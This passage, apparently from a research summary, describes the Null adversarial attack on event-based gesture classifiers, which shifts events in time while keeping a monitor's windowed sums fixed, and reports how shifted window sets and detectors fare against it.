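Shifting the monitor's windows makes the changes visible. If the windows start four bins later, bin 7 falls in a different window from bins 1 and 2, so the move changes two of the sums. To measure this, Dipu and colleagues add up the changes in all the sums and divide by the total number of events. When 10 percent of the events move, the result can be at most 0.2, because each move takes one event from one sum and adds it to another. With windows shifted by four bins the value was 0.137, so at least two thirds of the moved events crossed into another window.

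A defender could therefore check several sets of windows at once. When the attack had to keep the sums unchanged for one, two and three sets, its success rate on the convolutional network was 75, 62 and 37 percent, respectively. The recurrent network stayed almost as vulnerable as before. Choosing the windows at random also exposed most attacks, but in a separate simulation this helped only a detector that knew which windows had been chosen.

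Dipu and colleagues also compared Null with the timing attack by Yu and colleagues, the sparse dynamic attack, the Gumbel-softmax attack by Yao and colleagues, and a version of Null that could move events anywhere in time. Only Null succeeded while leaving the sums unchanged, which the other attacks do not try to do. Yet preserving the sums made little difference to detection in practice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector scored 0.93 on the Gumbel-softmax attack but little better than 0.5 on the other four attacks, including Null.

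The high score fits the Gumbel-softmax attack's very large perturbations. The low scores may reflect a weak detector, because the sparse dynamic attack and two of the timing attacks changed the sums in ways a better detector could use. Null's changes are also small only when measured by the monitor's sums. On gestures, it succeeded on 52 percent of recordings with an average shift of at most 200 milliseconds. When each event could move by only one fine bin, success on the convolutional network fell to 35 percent.
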